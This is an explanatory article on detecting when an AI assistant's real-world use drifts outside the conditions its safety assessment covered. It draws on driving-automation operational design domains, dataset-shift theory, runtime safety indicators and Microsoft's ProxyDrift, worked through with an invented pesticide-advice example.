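# Detecting When the Use of an AI System Moves Outside What Its Safety Assessment Covered

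## What it means for use to move outside a safety assessment

A safety assessment is the body of tests and reasoning that someone uses to judge whether an AI system is acceptable to deploy. It applies to certain users, tasks, languages, tools and settings, called its covered conditions. After release, people find other uses for the system, so the original assessment covers a smaller share of what the system does. Most methods for monitoring this change come from two older fields. Safety engineers developed ways to state a system's operating limits, and statisticians developed ways to tell whether two batches of data differ.

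### Why the evidence is conditional

Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from English-language office work, run them through an assistant and find no unsafe replies. If the true rate of unsafe replies were above about 0.3 per cent, this result would occur less than one time in twenty (the figure solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05). The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent for prompts drawn in the same way. The tests give no bound for prompts in another language or about drug doses. Good behaviour may carry over from one language to another, but an assessor who relies on this needs separate evidence for it. If testers write the prompts by hand instead of drawing them at random, the tests don't support even the 0.3 per cent bound.

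In safety engineering, a safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. The standard definition it cites requires a case that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". AI researchers kept this condition when they adopted safety cases. One widely used definition, by Buhl and colleagues, refers to a system that is safe enough "to deploy in a given way".

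Feakins and colleagues think that work on AI safety cases has borrowed too little from older industries, where engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. On their reading, safety cases for advanced AI are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because its developer could find nothing wrong with it. That is a little harsh, since they acknowledge that the same literature also mentions monitoring after release. But the criticism matters when use changes, because if a safety case covers only release, nobody has the job of checking whether the setting it describes still matches the real one.

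### The operational design domain

Automated driving has the most developed way of stating where a system's safety evidence applies. *J3016* (2018), a vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving system or one of its features is "specifically designed to function". These may include weather, geography, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle operates only within a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. In another, a driverless lorry carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along a fixed route.

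Under the standard, when a vehicle leaves its domain, either a human takes over the driving, or a person or system brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by parking it on the hard shoulder. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* turns this into three things a developer has to demonstrate: the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, it detects when they no longer hold, and it then reaches a safe state. The safety argument therefore has to cover detection as well as safe driving inside the domain.

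*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) states that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the domain. A vehicle might still drive well on a road outside its domain, but its developer has no argument that it will. Rules can also limit the domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours under the hospital's rules. If the robot enters the corridor during those hours, it has left its domain, even if it navigates well.

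Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea from vehicles to AI systems in general, including models that handle text and images. The proposed domain description has five categories:

- the application;
- the users and other people involved;
- the interfaces and components through which harm can arise;
- protected characteristics, among them age and language;
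- assets such as data and computing equipment.

Under Khlaaf's approach, a developer whose model serves many domains would carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because without such limits there are too many possible applications to evaluate. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no standard procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle. This seems right about what a sound assessment needs, but it is harder to reconcile with how companies sell general assistants, since buyers often have not decided on a use in advance.

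Writing the domain down is difficult even for machines with sensors. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European aviation regulator has extended the concept to any AI-based system, and that descriptions of the domain often turn out incomplete. Experts can usually give the range of a single quantity, such as altitude, but it is sometimes almost impossible to specify beforehand how the quantities constrain one another, as weather constrains landing speed. Conversational AI adds a further difficulty, because no instrument can measure whether a conversation is "office work" the way an altimeter measures altitude.

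A stated domain can also be wider than the evidence behind it. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for cars on the European market. Its domain excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which the model may never have learned if the training images contained only a few examples. Similarly, a company's terms may permit any lawful use of an assistant that testers tried only in English. Using it in Portuguese is then permitted but outside the covered conditions, and whether the assessment still applies depends on those conditions.

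A deployer also cannot count on the model to refuse uses that nobody assessed. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models given a specific job accept the requests that belong to it and refuse the rest. It reports that all the models it evaluated were unreliable at this, including the strongest, although simple additions to the prompt improved refusals substantially. Later models may do better. Unless someone has shown that they do, people will get answers to out-of-scope questions, and the only evidence of this will be in the system's traffic.

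### Three kinds of dataset shift

Machine-learning researchers describe the same problem in terms of probability. Let x be an input and y the correct label or outcome for it. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), and dataset shift means that this distribution differs between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The joint distribution can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and the classical kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

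Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct labels, P(y|x), does not. An example from Hodge and colleagues is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A pedestrian should get the same label at night as during the day, so the rule that links images to correct labels is the same. But the model learned an approximation of that rule from daytime images only, and its tests may have checked the approximation only on daytime images.

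Label shift means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays fixed. It suits cases in which the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia epidemic, in which more patients have the disease but it looks the same in each of them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80 per cent of pneumonia patients cough and 20 per cent of other patients do. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31 per cent. If the epidemic raises the share to four in ten, the probability becomes 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73 per cent. A model that learned the old figure and has not changed since will now miss cases.

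With concept shift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Suppose a tax authority raises the limit on a deduction. Employees ask about it in the same words as last week, but last week's correct answer is now wrong. A monitor that reads only inputs cannot detect this, because the inputs have not changed. In practice, concept shift seldom occurs alone. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives COVID-19 as an example, because the pandemic disrupted models that predict how many patients a hospital will hold. But admissions also shifted sharply towards higher-risk patients, so P(x) was changing too.

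The categories are less distinct than the formulas suggest. In the pneumonia example, the share of coughing patients rises from 26 to 44 per cent, so P(x) changes, and what a cough indicates, P(y|x), changes too. Definitions also differ. Most require P(y|x) to stay fixed under covariate shift, but *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops the requirement because an unmeasured factor can easily affect both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. Monitoring that detects a change in P(x) cannot identify which kind of shift produced it without labels or an assumption about what stayed fixed. Labels are a particular problem for an open-ended assistant because there is rarely one correct answer. The nearest equivalent of y is a judgement about what would count as an acceptable reply.

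### Drift, unusual inputs and changed models

Input drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, so it cannot be detected from a single conversation. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those in the reference sample, which is the set a monitor compares with live traffic (everything the deployed system receives, including files and tool results). Either can occur without the other. If spreadsheet questions grow from a tenth of traffic to a third, the inputs have drifted even though each question looks familiar. If one user pastes in a page of medieval Latin, that input is out of distribution, but the overall distribution has hardly changed. A test that compares batches of inputs would catch the growth in spreadsheet questions but miss the Latin, while a detector that scores inputs one at a time would catch only the Latin.

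A model can also change while people keep using it in the same way. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested for such changes by keeping the input constant. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to language models through 189 application programming interface (API) endpoints, which companies provide so that other firms' software can send requests to a model. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its first token, or word fragment, of output. Those probabilities vary between identical requests, so the researchers flagged only changes that were large both in absolute terms and relative to the endpoint's history. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. No provider has confirmed any of them. Of the providers the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two would not share details,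 though one of these said that it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software. Still, a change of this sort can undermine a safety assessment, and a monitor that checks only inputs would not detect it.

Once a monitor is running, it is easy to mistake drift for harm. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers watch a model's inputs because the true outcomes arrive late or never (a loan may take months to default), even though input drift correlates only weakly with lost performance. The size of the drift is a poor guide as well. A database fault that blanks a whole group of input columns might barely affect a model, while a short delay in refreshing one other column could damage its performance badly. The paper's cases are models that predict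 things like cancelled subscriptions, and the relation may be different for a language assistant, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be stronger. The term "harmful shift" is therefore best kept for input drift that raises the rate of unsafe or wrong behaviour above a set tolerance.

The opposite mistake is to take steady inputs as a sign that the assessment still applies. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK. The car is outside its domain from the first mile, but the traffic it meets may stay much the same for years. If so, a monitor that compared each month's driving with the previous month's would not raise an alarm.

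### An invented example

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer assessed an assistant for office work by English-speaking adults. The assistant receives one million conversations a day. A messaging app built on its API becomes popular among farm workers, who begin asking it in Portuguese about mixing pesticides. The prevalence of these conversations, meaning their share of live traffic, starts at 1 in 100,000, or ten a day.

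These conversations fall outside the covered conditions because the task, the language, the users' occupation and the interface are all different. The developer also does not know whether all the users are adults. The assistant may answer them well, but a wrong dilution or a bad combination of products can injure the person spraying the mixture, and the developer has no test results on how well the assistant answers such questions.

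The farm workers' ten conversations a day are a real but extremely small drift. If spreadsheet questions rose by five percentage points at the end of the financial year, the change would involve 50,000 conversations a day, five thousand times as many, quite possibly with no effect on safety. And if the farm workers had been having ten conversations a day since launch, there would be no drift, but their use would be just as far outside the assessment.

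Overall safety figures would not reveal the problem either. Even if every pesticide answer were unsafe, the bound for the whole service would rise only from 0.3 per cent to about 0.301 per cent (0.99999 × 0.3 + 0.00001 × 100). This calculation generously assumes that the earlier bound of 0.3 per cent holds for all the other traffic. For the farm workers, the tests do not rule out any rate of unsafe answers, even 100 per cent.

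## Turning the assessed conditions into things that can be measured

The developer in the pesticide example cannot check live traffic against a phrase like "English-language office work" until it turns the phrase into quantities that software can count. To do this, it goes through the assessment claim by claim and writes down what each one assumes about how people use the system. For each assumption, it picks a measurement that would show the assumption failing, sets a limit on it and names a person or team to watch it. The claim that fewer than 0.3 per cent of replies are unsafe, for instance, assumes that live prompts resemble the 1,000 test prompts. Those were all in English, so one useful measurement is the number of conversations in other languages.

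### Deriving the measurements from the safety argument

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) developed a systematic way to do this for self-driving vehicles. Their method starts from the written safety argument, which splits a large claim ("the object detector meets its safety requirement") into smaller claims with evidence for each. For every element of the argument, engineers ask what could happen on the road that would invalidate it. They add each possible challenge to the argument, along with the evidence that would support the challenge, to produce an "operational dialectic argument". For each piece of potential counter-evidence, they then define a monitor, a criterion for judging what it records, and a trigger.

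One challenge is that the detector performs worse in service than in tests. The monitor counts missed pedestrians across the whole fleet, the criterion is misses per 1,000 miles, and the trigger is a rate 10 per cent above the test rate. In this example, the test results were well within the safety requirement, so the trigger fires while the detector still meets it, and the engineers have time to investigate. Other triggers are more routine, such as an unapproved software version or more than six months since the last camera calibration. The trigger closest to what a language assistant needs is "operational images outside of test distribution". It is also the vaguest, because it does not specify how far outside or how many images.

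The method depends on engineers thinking of the right challenges. Challenges that negate a covered condition can catch uses that nobody foresaw. Nobody assessing an office assistant would have written down "farm workers ask about pesticides", but they could easily have written "people use a language we did not test", and that would have been enough.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also require a named organisation to collect the information. For a car, this might be the fleet owner, a servicing centre or the manufacturer. A similar choice arises for an assistant inside another company's app, because the developer receives the requests but only the app company knows its customers.

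The reasoning behind each limit needs recording too. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for doubts about a claim, with separate fields for the rationale, the potential impact and the underlying assumption, such as that the test data are representative. It calls for a justification for dismissing a doubt as well as for raising one. A later reviewer can then see why the developer decided, for example, that foreign-language use was harmless.

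### The office assistant, condition by condition

The table applies the procedure to the invented assistant. Its limits and owners are invented too.

| Condition | What the tests assumed | Measurement | Limit that prompts a review | Owner | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Automatic language identification | Over 50 conversations a week in one untested language | Evaluation team | Observed, with some errors |
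| Domain | Office work | Topic classifier | Over 50 a week on an untested topic that could cause injury | Safety team | Inferred |
| User expertise | User can spot a bad answer | Wording and follow-up questions in a monthly sample | One in 20 users appears unable to check the answer | Research team | Inferred, weakly |
| Age | Adults | None in the traffic | Any app without an age check | Policy team | Not observed |
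| Tools attached | Calendar and spreadsheet | Tool list in each request | Any other tool | Engineering team | Observed |
| Length of task | Up to 20 messages | Messages and tool calls | Over 1 per cent of an account's conversations exceed 20 messages | Evaluation team | Observed within one conversation |
| Access route | Developer's own website | Account and API key | Any account that serves another company's users | Partnerships team | Account observed, product inferred |

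The farm workers' ten conversations a day come to 70 a week, so the language limit would prompt a review on the sixth day if the identifier recognised them all. A limit of 1 per cent of traffic would have allowed 10,000 Portuguese conversations a day. But a low limit makes false alarms more likely. If the language identifier mistook one English conversation in 100,000 for Portuguese, it would flag another ten a day, and someone would have to read the flagged conversations to find the ones that were really in Portuguese.

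Expertise and age are harder to measure. A farmer with thirty years' experience and a teenager on a first job could type the same question about dilution. The messaging app may hold its users' dates of birth without sending them to the developer. When nobody can measure a condition, the developer can either make the app company enforce it or stop relying on it and test the assistant with users who don't meet it. Leaving "adults only" in the assessment without doing either is the worst choice, because the claim then looks better supported than it is.

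A table like this also treats the conditions one at a time. Testers may have covered long tasks and spreadsheet tools separately but never together, so a long spreadsheet task would be untested even though it breaks no single limit. Checking every combination becomes impractical as conditions are added. Seven conditions with four possible values each give 4^7, or 16,384, combinations, and a million conversations spread evenly across them would put only about 61 in each. The developer therefore has to choose which combinations to check, based on where a mistake would do the most harm.

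### Indicators that can falsify a claim

Autonomous-vehicle engineers call measurements of this kind safety performance indicators, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that such an indicator compares a metric with a threshold, and the result bears on a particular claim in the safety case. A dashboard that plots the languages in use becomes an indicator only when someone sets a threshold and specifies which claim fails when traffic crosses it. Indicators can be lagging, such as a count of injuries, or leading, such as the number of Portuguese conversations, which can rise before anyone gets hurt.

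*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a third component, exposure, which is the time or number of events over which the metric accumulates. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself using a vision system, with a backup that should disengage the vision system when that system fails. The backup worked in 24 of 32 tests, so Denney and Pai estimate its reliability at 0.75. They add one standard deviation to get about 0.83, and from this derive an indicator that allows at most two failures in ten taxiing operations.

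The numbers are only illustrative, but it is easy to set a limit badly. If the backup's true reliability is exactly 0.75, the chance of three or more failures in ten operations is 47 per cent (from the binomial distribution), so the indicator would fail almost half the time even if nothing had changed. Anyone who sets a limit should first calculate how often it would be breached by chance.

A failed indicator ought to change the safety case, but traditional practice allowed little scope for such changes. *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), describes the older attitude that if engineers have to update the argument after operation begins, it was invalid from the start. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed revising the case throughout the system's life and linking monitoring to changes in the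 argument.

Denney and Pai give an example of such a revision. In their example, operators delay the backup's disengagement to get more aircraft through the runway, and it then fails four times in ten operations. Adding the new counts to the old gives 30 successes in 42 trials, which lowers estimated reliability from 0.75 to 0.714. The same data raise the estimate of how often runway markings are obscured from 5 to 6.7 per cent. Together these changes raise the estimated probability of the aircraft leaving the side of the runway from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. That is 1.49 times the approved level, but the risk stays in the same "low" category, so a safety case that recorded only the category would not show the change.

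They also insist that the metric keep counting failures against the original requirement after operators have relaxed it. Similarly, a developer that widens its terms of use to permit farming questions will be tempted to count them as covered, but it should keep counting them as uncovered until someone has tested the assistant on them.

### Updating confidence from runtime counts

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, wanted a rule that reacts faster to bad news. Subjective logic describes the state of a claim with three numbers that add up to one: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). With r observations in favour, s against and a constant W, usually 2,

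b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W).

Their claim concerns a traffic cone detector, which found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. Belief is therefore 2,334/2,442, or 0.956, disbelief is 0.043 and uncertainty is 0.001. (The calculation below leaves out the uncertainty they then add for doubts about the test data.) During simulated driving, a monitor groups camera frames in tens and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half the cones within range.

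Suppose two frames in a window of ten are violations. Taken alone, the window gives a belief of 8/12, or 0.667, and a disbelief of 2/12, or 0.167. The update first pools this evidence with the claim's, in effect adding the counts, and belief barely changes, from 0.956 to 0.955. A penalty then shifts belief to disbelief in proportion to the window's disbelief. If the share shifted is exactly 0.167, belief drops to 0.796 and disbelief rises to 0.203. In their simulations, belief fell after violations and recovered slowly.

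The penalty is a policy choice, and Herd, Heinemann and colleagues say that it departs from Bayesian updating, so 0.796 is not the probability that the claim is true. The figure also depends heavily on the length of the window. If the same two violations fell in a window of 100 frames, the penalty would shift only 2 per cent of the belief, leaving it at about 0.94. The claim is also measured in cones, while the monitor's results are measured in frames. Most importantly, the simulator provides the position of every cone, but nobody has equivalent information about which of an assistant's replies were unsafe. A developer can still run the same update on whether each conversation met a covered condition.

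Pooling results across conditions can also hide poor performance in a rare one. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations and keep separate counts for each. They tested this on a pedestrian detector with a public set of driving images. The detector found 65 per cent of the people over all conditions, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They estimated its detection rate in that situation at 25 per cent, with far more uncertainty than for the overall rate.

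When the situation is uncertain, Herd, Kelly and Trapp's method divides the evidence. If the system assigns probability 0.8 to fog and 0.2 to clear weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear-weather count. This would suit an assistant whose topic classifier returns probabilities. They conclude that misjudged situations mostly blur the differences between groups and do not produce false confidence. That seems too optimistic for very small groups. If a classifier wrongly files 1 per cent of the 4,242 clear-daytime observations under fog, the misfiled observations outnumber the 22 real fog observations. By the paper's formulas, the fog estimate then rises from 0.25 to about 0.51 while its uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030.

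### Trials on machines and proposals for frontier AI

Most of the practical work concerns vehicles and robots. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that evaluates an assurance case (a broader term that includes safety cases) from runtime data, and applies its approach to an underwater vehicle. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that reopens a claim when its confidence score drops below a threshold such as 0.95, but implements only the stage before deployment, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. Denney and Pai have a preliminary tool that reads data from sensors or simulations and shows which indicators have failed.

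For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, the published work is mostly proposals. Cârlan and co-authors proposed dynamic safety cases for such systems in December 2024. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a quick way to investigate doubts that arise after deployment, starting with the most significant. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends explicit "validity boundaries", which state the model version, deployment context and capability level beyond which a case no longer holds. It also recommends listing the events that force a reassessment, including a change in the scope of deployment.

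*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies three obstacles to using such a system at frontier scale: operational data arrive faster than people can absorb them, automatically revising an argument is computationally hard, and there are no common standards for managing the evidence. These obstacles mostly concern automatic revision, so a developer could already keep a table of conditions with counts and limits, and have a person revise the argument.

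### Messages, conversations and accounts

Every figure in such a table depends on whether the developer counts conversations, messages or accounts. Suppose the assistant's million daily conversations average five messages each, while the farm workers' ten conversations average 30. The farm workers then account for 0.001 per cent of conversations but 0.006 per cent of messages (300 out of 5 million). If the developer counts accounts, they are a single customer, and all of that customer's traffic is outside the covered conditions.

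A single message often lacks the information a classifier needs. "And for 20 litres?" could refer to paint, soup or weedkiller. But one label for a whole conversation can hide a change of subject, as when someone asks for help with an invoice and then asks about the chemical listed on it. A sensible compromise is to label each message using the earlier ones as context, then total the labels by conversation and by account. Account totals can still hide what individual users do, since one account may serve thousands of an app's users.

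The unit of measurement also has to match the one used in the tests. If testers scored single replies, their upper bound of 0.3 per cent is the chance that any one reply is unsafe. The chance that a conversation with 30 replies contains an unsafe one could then be as high as 8.6 per cent (1 − 0.997^30, if the replies are independent). This calculation also assumes that the thirtieth reply is as safe as the first, which single-reply tests don't check.

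Messages in the same conversation also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they resemble one another. A standard correction divides the number of messages by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the farm workers' 300 messages provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones. The update rule of Herd, Heinemann and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it treats successive windows of video as independent, although a cone hidden behind another in one window may stay hidden in the next. They leave the correction to future work.

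### What an agent reads

For an agent, a model that carries out a task by using tools, the natural unit to measure is the session, from the user's instruction to the end of the task. Typed prompts are only a small part of it. Suppose the messaging app adds web search and an ordering tool, and a user types twelve words in English asking for the right dose and a new supply. The agent then reads 20,000 words of product labels and forum posts, mostly in Portuguese. The prompt is 0.06 per cent of what the model has read, but a monitor that checks only prompts would record only a short request in English. The developer therefore needs to record each input's source (user, file, web page or other tool result) and check the inputs from each source separately against the assessed conditions.

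The agent's own actions also determine what it reads next. Let x₁ be the user's instruction, aₜ the agent's action at step t, and hₜ everything in the session before that action. The probability of a session is then

P(x₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) P(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ),

where π is the model's probability of choosing an action and the last factor is the probability that the tool or web page returns a given input. Only x₁ comes from the user, unless the user steps in again. A new model version that writes different search queries will read different pages even if every user behaves exactly as before. A monitor would report input drift, and the developer might go looking for new users who don't exist. To find the cause, it can run the old and new versions on the same instructions with the same tools.

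Recorded sessions are a poor substitute for such a run. Replaying an old session shows a new model the pages that the old model chose, which the new model may never visit in real use. The agent has to carry out the task itself in a controlled environment.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case describe the whole system, including the software around the model, its access to tools and the environment where it operates. The assistant's "tools attached" row therefore needs more than each tool's name. A spreadsheet tool that could only read files during the tests may later gain permission to change them. Web search can keep the same name and permissions while the pages it returns change.

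## Choosing what to compare live traffic with

The developer can enforce a limit of 50 Portuguese conversations a week just by counting them. It can notice a change in the mix of uses only by comparing live traffic with something else. That could be the model's training data, the inputs from the safety evaluations, traffic from the first weeks after launch, a rolling window of recent traffic, or the written description of intended use, which contains rules but no inputs.

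### Five candidates

Whether traffic looks normal or alarming can depend on the reference it is compared with. The table shows this for three versions of the invented example. In the first, farm workers have asked about pesticides since launch. In the second, they start asking six months after launch. In the third, spreadsheet questions, which the tests covered, rise from 10 to 15 per cent of traffic at the end of the financial year. The table assumes a method that can detect all three, although ten conversations in a million would be hard to detect.

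| Reference | Pesticides since launch | Pesticides from month six | Year-end spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Safety evaluation inputs | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Launch traffic | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Rolling window | No alarm | Alarm at first, then none | Alarm at the rise and again at the fall |
| Written description | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

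Comparing live traffic with training data helps show whether the model was trained on similar inputs. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of machine-learning monitoring, describes out-of-distribution detection as flagging samples far outside the training distribution. This suits a classifier trained on a few thousand images. But a large language model's training data probably included plenty of Portuguese text about pesticides, so the farm workers' questions would resemble that data even though nobody has tested the model's answers to them.

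Comparing live traffic with the inputs from the safety evaluations helps the developer judge more directly whether the tests covered this kind of use. But testers choose many of their prompts to make the model fail. OpenAI describes the "Production Benchmarks" it reports for GPT-5.4 as deliberately difficult, built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. If half of a test set consists of attempts to defeat the safeguards, traffic from well-behaved users will differ greatly from it, and a shift towards it would be a bad sign. Only the test inputs that represent ordinary use belong in a reference sample. Even those provide little information about behaviour that depends on a feature rare in the tests but common in deployment, such as toxic language, as *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety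 Evaluation* (2026) argues formally.

Comparing live traffic with launch traffic shows only whether use has changed since release. Launch traffic is easy to collect and has the format of real requests. But if the farm workers arrived on the first day, their questions are part of the baseline. Early users may also differ from later ones, and the comparison will then show a change that has more to do with who signs up first than with safety.

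A rolling window shows whether anything has changed recently. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) credits Kifer and co-authors (2004) with the scheme, which compares a reference window of older data with a window of the most recent data. This method can miss slow drift. Suppose medical questions gain 0.2 percentage points of traffic every week, and the alarm goes off when a share is one point above the reference. If the reference is always the previous week, the alarm never goes off, even though the share rises 10.4 points in a year. A comparison with launch traffic would have set off the alarm in week five.

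A rolling comparison catches sudden changes, but only briefly. If the farm workers all arrive in one week, their traffic is part of the reference by the next, and the alarm stops even if no one has investigated. Changing the length of the window improves detection of either sudden or gradual change at the expense of the other. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), which reviews detectors that track a classifier's results, notes that large windows may miss rapid drift and small ones may miss gradual change.

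Comparing live traffic with the written description shows whether the developer intended a use. The description exists before there is any traffic, so this comparison can detect the pesticide questions however long they have been going on. But the description usually doesn't give the proportion of traffic expected for each use, and, as with the traffic-sign detector, it can cover more than was tested.

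### Keeping a fixed and a rolling reference

A developer should keep two reference samples, one fixed and one rolling. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) tests drift detectors with both. The rolling reference window moves forward along with the current window. With the fixed reference, each new batch is compared with the same static "pre-drift" set. The researchers knew this set was pre-drift because they added the drift themselves. A developer with a real product has to establish that its fixed reference comes from conditions the safety assessment covered.

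The best material for the fixed reference is therefore the part of the safety evaluations that represents ordinary use. If there is too little of it, the developer can take a random sample of launch traffic, remove anything outside the written description and test the assistant on the rest. These steps are needed because the raw sample only shows what early users did, which the safety assessment may not have covered.

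Using both comparisons helps narrow down the cause of an alarm. If only the rolling comparison raises an alarm, traffic has changed suddenly but still resembles what testers covered, as it might when staff return from a holiday. An alarm from the fixed comparison alone suggests slow drift, or an unassessed use that has been there from the start. If both raise an alarm, something new has probably arrived in the last few weeks.

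If usage changes with the seasons, a fixed reference sample taken in June may cause an alarm every December. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, distinguish this recurring drift, in which an old distribution comes back, from abrupt, incremental and gradual drift. The developer can avoid these alarms by spreading the fixed sample over a year, or by comparing each December with a December that the safety assessment covered.

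A fixed sample also adds the same sampling error to every comparison. If spreadsheet questions are 10 per cent of assessed use, a random sample of 1,000 inputs will contain about 100 of them, but it could contain 80. Spreadsheet use would then look two points too high in every later week. Because the weekly comparisons share this error, ten weekly alarms are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and Pullu and colleagues warn that a shared reference makes the usual error rates hard to interpret.

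The developer should replace the fixed reference when a new assessment has covered the new inputs, not merely because the old reference causes too many alarms. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) recommends rebuilding a small set of test questions that stands in for a larger one after material changes to an agent's models, prompts, tools or execution system, or after sustained shifts in the results on individual questions. For a reference sample, by contrast, such changes are a reason to rerun the safety tests, and the old inputs can stay if the tests pass and the covered uses are the same. The developer should also keep each retired reference, because a series of small, reasonable replacements can add up to a large change that goes unnoticed, as with a rolling window.

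### Microsoft's ProxyDrift

Whichever reference developers choose, they need a way to measure how far live traffic has moved from it. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system that compares test sets with traffic in Microsoft's office software. Privacy rules stop the developers from reading users' requests, so the system describes each interaction in 21 dimensions inside the protected environment, and only the descriptions leave. A language model produces 17 of the dimensions, including the user's intent, the subject area, the emotional tone and the expected length of the output. Software measures the other four directly: the number of characters, the number of words, the language and the types of file attached.

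For each dimension, ProxyDrift computes the Jensen–Shannon distance between the production distribution P and the test set's distribution O. Let M be the average of the two, (P + O)/2. Then

JSD(P, O) = √{ [½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(O‖M)] / ln 2 }, with D(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ).

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no categories. Levit and colleagues chose it because it is highly sensitive to categories that appear in only one of the distributions.

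Suppose that 90 per cent of production requests are in English and 10 per cent in Portuguese, while the test set is entirely English. Then P = (0.9, 0.1), O = (1, 0) and M = (0.95, 0.05). The two divergences are

D(P‖M) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.0207

D(O‖M) = ln(1/0.95) = 0.0513.

Their average is 0.0360. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.0519, and the square root of that is 0.228.

A distance of 0.228 is hard to interpret on its own, so ProxyDrift corrects for chance. It shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances. The alignment score is 1 minus the real distance divided by this average, with a minimum of 0. In the example, each shuffle either leaves the test set all English, at a distance of 0.228, or makes it all Portuguese, at 0.871. The average is 0.549, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.228/0.549, or 0.585. Microsoft's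 researchers call scores below a third "bad", scores of at least two thirds "good", and scores in between, like this one, "average".

The last step combines the dimensions into one score. Experts weight each dimension by importance, with intent counting for more than formality, and ProxyDrift reduces the weight of dimensions that repeat information. It takes the dimensions in order of importance multiplied by entropy (a measure of how varied the values are in production). For each one, it adds up the fractions of that dimension's information shared with each earlier dimension, multiplies the total by 0.8 and subtracts the result from 1. It then multiplies the importance weight by this number, or by zero if the number is negative. For example, if the character count completely determined the word-count band, the word count would keep a fifth of its weight.

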